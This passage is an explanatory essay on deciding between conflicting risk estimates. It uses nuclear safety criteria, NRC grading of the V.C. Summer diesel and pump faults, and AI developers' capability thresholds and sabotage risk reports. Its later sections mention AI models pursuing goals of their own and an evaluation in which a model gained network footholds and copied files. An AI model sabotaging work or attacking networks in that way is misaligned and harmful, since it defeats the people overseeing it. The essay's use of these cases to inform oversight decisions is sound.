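The objection is strong against treating agreement as proof, but weaker against having a common criterion. If every team used its own criterion, their results would differ for so many reasons that a mistake by one team would be hard to notice. A common criterion does less harm if the teams keep measurements that would let them replace it, such as peak temperatures or full records of each attempt. Each institute could also run a smaller set of its own tasks alongside the shared ones. If a model looked harmless on the shared tasks but dangerous on several of the others,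 the institutes would have a reason to re-examine the common criterion.

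## Deciding while a disagreement remains

Regulators and companies often have to act before experts settle their differences. A gap between two results matters to the decision only if they fall on different sides of an acceptance criterion. The four PRAs of the EPR reactor gave between 0.30 and 0.62 core damage accidents per million years of operation. The strictest national criterion in a recent survey is 1 per million years, so all four results would meet every criterion in the survey. Results of 9 and 11 per million years are much closer in relative terms, but a regulator with a criterion of 10 would accept one and reject the other.

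### One plant under several criteria

Regulators can agree on a plant's core damage frequency and still reach different decisions. Julin and colleagues give the US safety goal as fewer than 100 core damage accidents per million years (10⁻⁴ a year) and the Finnish design objective as fewer than 10 (10⁻⁵ a year). A design with an estimated 30 accidents per million years would therefore pass in the United States, but its designers would have to change it to pass in Finland.

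*Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) reports a newer survey of national criteria. The survey separates *limits*, which a plant must not exceed, from *objectives*, which it should try to meet. The table applies some of these national criteria to a plant with a result of 30.

| Country | Criterion, per million years | Plant with a result of 30 |
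|---|---|---|
| United States | Objective of 100 | Meets it |
| Finland | 10: objective for existing plants, limit for new ones | Misses the objective if existing, breaks the limit if new |
| Switzerland (existing plants) | Limit of 100, objective of 10 | Within the limit, misses the objective |
| Hungary | Limit of 100 for existing plants, 10 for new ones | Passes only if existing |
| Netherlands | Limit of 1 | Breaks it |
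| Belgium, Germany, Spain, Sweden | No number set by the regulator | No numerical test |

The criteria also cover different accidents. France's limit of 10 for new plants includes fires, earthquakes and other hazards, while its objective of 1 leaves them out. Someone who compares a PRA that omits fires to the French limit could pass a plant that should fail.

In the UK, the yearly risk of death that a new facility poses to someone off the site should be no higher than 1 in 10,000, and the regulator will generally not press for improvements if the risk is below 1 in a million. If two estimates both fall between these levels, the regulator may not need to choose between them, because both raise the question of whether the owner could reasonably do more.

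### How the NRC grades a plant's mistakes

When US inspectors find that an owner's mistake has weakened a plant's defences, the NRC grades the mistake by how much it added to the core damage frequency. In its simplest form, the calculation is

added CDF = (CDF with the fault − normal CDF) × days the fault lasted / 365

The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026) sets the boundaries between four colours.

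| Colour | Added core damage accidents per million years |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 |
| White | Over 1, up to 10 |
| Yellow | Over 10, up to 100 |
| Red | Over 100 |

An inspector makes the first assessment. If the grade might be worse than Green, a review panel sets a preliminary colour, and the owner can reply in writing or at a public conference. The panel then makes a final decision, which the owner can appeal. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. It uses the "best available information", meaning what is ready to use at the time, so neither side can delay the grade indefinitely by promising a better analysis.

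### The cracked fuel pipe at V.C. Summer

In November 2022, staff at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina began a 24-hour test of one of its two emergency diesel generators. A fuel pipe leaked, and they stopped the engine after about six hours. Similar parts had cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020, and the owner, Dominion Energy, had replaced them without correcting the underlying weakness.

NRC staff estimated in the preliminary report, *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), that the fault had added 29.2 core damage accidents per million years, which made the fault Yellow. Carr (2023) replied for Dominion in *Regulatory Conference Supporting Documentation* with a figure of 5.49, which would make it White.

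| Cause of accident | NRC | Dominion |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 28.0 | 2.19 |
| Internal events and floods | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Earthquakes | 0.04 | 2.51 |
| High winds and tornadoes | 0.54 | Not listed |
| Total | 29.2 | 5.49 |

The dispute was about whether the crew could set up the portable pumps and generators that plants have kept since Fukushima before the core overheated. In the most important accidents, a fire cuts off grid power, the other diesel is unavailable, and the steam-driven pump that should supply the steam generators also fails. The NRC assumed that the crew could not then set up the portable equipment in time.

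Dominion argued that the damaged diesel would have run for six hours before failing, powering an electric pump that would have kept the reactor cool while its decay heat fell. According to Dominion's simulations, the crew would then have had about six more hours to restore the water supply, which would have taken roughly two and a half. Even if the diesel had run for only one hour, that would have been enough. The NRC had assumed the diesel would run for at least nine hours, but had credited the crew only with more time to restore power.

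The NRC had checked its grade by changing some assumptions. Its estimate rose to 31.7 with no credit for the portable equipment, to 36.0 with some of Dominion's inputs, and to 58.1 with double the chance that operators fail to connect another power source. Every version was Yellow, but none included the cooling before the diesel failed, because Dominion had not finished the simulations. The NRC acknowledged that the results might lower the estimate.

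In its December 2023 decision letter, *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station*, the NRC accepted Dominion's argument and made the final grade White. The plant received an extra inspection. The NRC did not publish a new estimate, but putting Dominion's fire figure into the NRC's table gives a total of 3.4, well inside White. Dominion had also refined other parts of its fire model, though it described these changes as minor compared with the credit for portable equipment. The NRC has said such credit has lowered the colour of other findings too.

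Dominion's earthquake figure is almost 60 times the NRC's, the largest relative gap in the table. But if the two sides exchanged those figures, the NRC's total would still be Yellow and Dominion's would still be White.

A later dispute at the same plant was about what counts as a working pump. In November 2025, the steam-driven pump ran too fast during a routine test and shut itself off. The NRC's preliminary grade was White. Dominion Energy's *Response to Apparent Violation* (2026) argues for Green because the pump would have done its safety job even though it failed the test. Supplying the steam generators takes about twice the flow used in the test, and the extra load slows the turbine's acceleration. Dominion calculated that the turbine would have peaked about 400 revolutions per minute below the shut-off speed. The pump had also worked in a real shutdown four weeks earlier, and nobody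 had adjusted it since.

The NRC had questioned whether a worn linkage that sometimes stuck would behave predictably. The agency kept the grade at White, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues white safety finding to V.C. Summer*. Dominion's criterion was the more relevant one because the pump's purpose is to supply the steam generators. But the test was direct evidence of a failure, while the argument that the pump would work in an emergency rested mostly on a calculation.

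### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

AI developers also tie decisions to thresholds, but usually describe those thresholds in words. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place. A model close to a threshold could therefore need those safeguards even if no test showed that it had crossed the threshold, as happened with Claude Opus 4.

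The NRC's grades, by contrast, depend on a best estimate. Suppose Dominion's estimate of 5.49 could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so the true figure lies between 1.8 and 16.5. The best estimate falls in the White range, but a rule that required the owner to rule out Yellow would grade the fault Yellow.

Anthropic faced a harder case in February 2026 with its AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerns a model's ability to automate entry-level AI research. If a model crosses it, Anthropic must identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it has reduced them. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

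Anthropic therefore did not rely on that judgement alone. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Reviewers who disagreed about whether the model had crossed the threshold would still get an analysis of the danger. The arrangement is weaker than having an outsider decide, because Anthropic both judges the model and writes the report. Since April 2026, its policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, to request an outside review of its risk reports.

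Anthropic also had to clarify what its threshold measured. The February 2026 version referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Anthropic specified in April that it meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve. If a model let researchers run twice as many experiments but a shortage of computing power held progress to 1.5 times its old rate, the model would cross the threshold under the first reading but not the second.

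In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises the February rewrite for breaking promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Any criterion that a company sets for itself has the weakness that the company can later change it. Outsiders can predict what a test result will lead to only if the rule is still the same when the result arrives.

### Choosing between conflicting results

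Suppose one team's result shows that an AI model is dangerous and another's shows that it is harmless. Adding safeguards to a harmless model is a false alarm, with cost A. Releasing a dangerous model without them is a missed danger, with cost M. If p is the chance that the more alarming result is right, then

expected cost of adding safeguards = (1 − p) × A

expected cost of not adding them = p × M

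Adding safeguards is cheaper when p is greater than A / (A + M). The table uses invented costs and sets p at 20%.

| False alarm | Missed danger | Waiting | Expected cost with safeguards | Expected cost without | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 0.8 | 20 | Act on the more alarming result |
| 10 | 30 | 9 | 8 | 6 | Weight the results; here, no safeguards |
| 10 | 30 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Wait for more evidence |
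| Varies by reader | Varies by reader | Varies by reader | – | – | Report both |

With the costs in the first row, nobody needs to estimate p carefully, because adding safeguards is cheaper whenever p is above about 1%. In the second row, the break-even point is 25%. Someone who put p at 30% would add safeguards, but that estimate is close enough to the break-even point that it is worth working out how much weight each result deserves.

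Waiting is best when it has smaller downsides than either immediate choice, counting any harm that could happen in the meantime. The table also assumes that the new evidence will settle the question. At V.C. Summer, waiting added little safety risk because the diesel was back in service the day after the test, so nobody was exposed to the fault during the 11 weeks between the preliminary and final grades. A company that keeps testing a model before release is in a similar position, but if people are already using the model, any danger continues while the company waits.

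Reporting both results works well when readers face different consequences or apply different criteria. If two PRAs of a new plant give 5 and 30 core damage accidents per million years, a US regulator can ignore the gap because both results meet its criterion, but a Finnish regulator can't, because only the lower result meets its stricter one. The evaluator should also explain why the results differ, since a reader who sees only the numbers may be tempted to average them.

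### What an average describes

Averaging makes sense when two teams are estimating the same quantity and disagree about a fact. Before the NRC accepted Dominion's simulations, an observer might have thought the two sides equally likely to be right about the diesel. That observer should have expected an added risk of about 17.3, the average of 29.2 and 5.49, even though neither side thought 17.3 was the best estimate. A risk of 17.3 is Yellow. To expect a White result, the observer would have needed at least 81% confidence in Dominion's figure. Once the simulations had settled the disagreement, there was no reason to keep averaging in the old estimate.

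If the teams are measuring different things, the weights in an average of their results aren't probabilities of anything. For example, the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of 17.4 hours at 50% reliability and 3.1 hours at 80%. The average, about 10 hours, isn't the horizon at either level or at the 65% midpoint, where the fitted curve gives about 8 hours.

Such an average also depends on how many teams chose each criterion. In the practice network example, the average of 40% for footholds and 12% for copied files is 26%. If a third team also counted footholds and got 40%, the average would rise to about 31%, although nobody had learned anything new about the model.

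A decision-maker who cares about both outcomes can combine them by giving each a cost. The model copied the file in 12% of runs, and in another 28% it gained a foothold but got no further. If a copied file would cost 100 and a foothold alone would cost 10, the expected cost per attack is

0.12 × 100 + 0.28 × 10 = 14.8

This figure is the expected loss from one attack, which the decision-maker can compare with the cost of preventing the attack. People can still disagree about the two costs without disputing either team's measurements.
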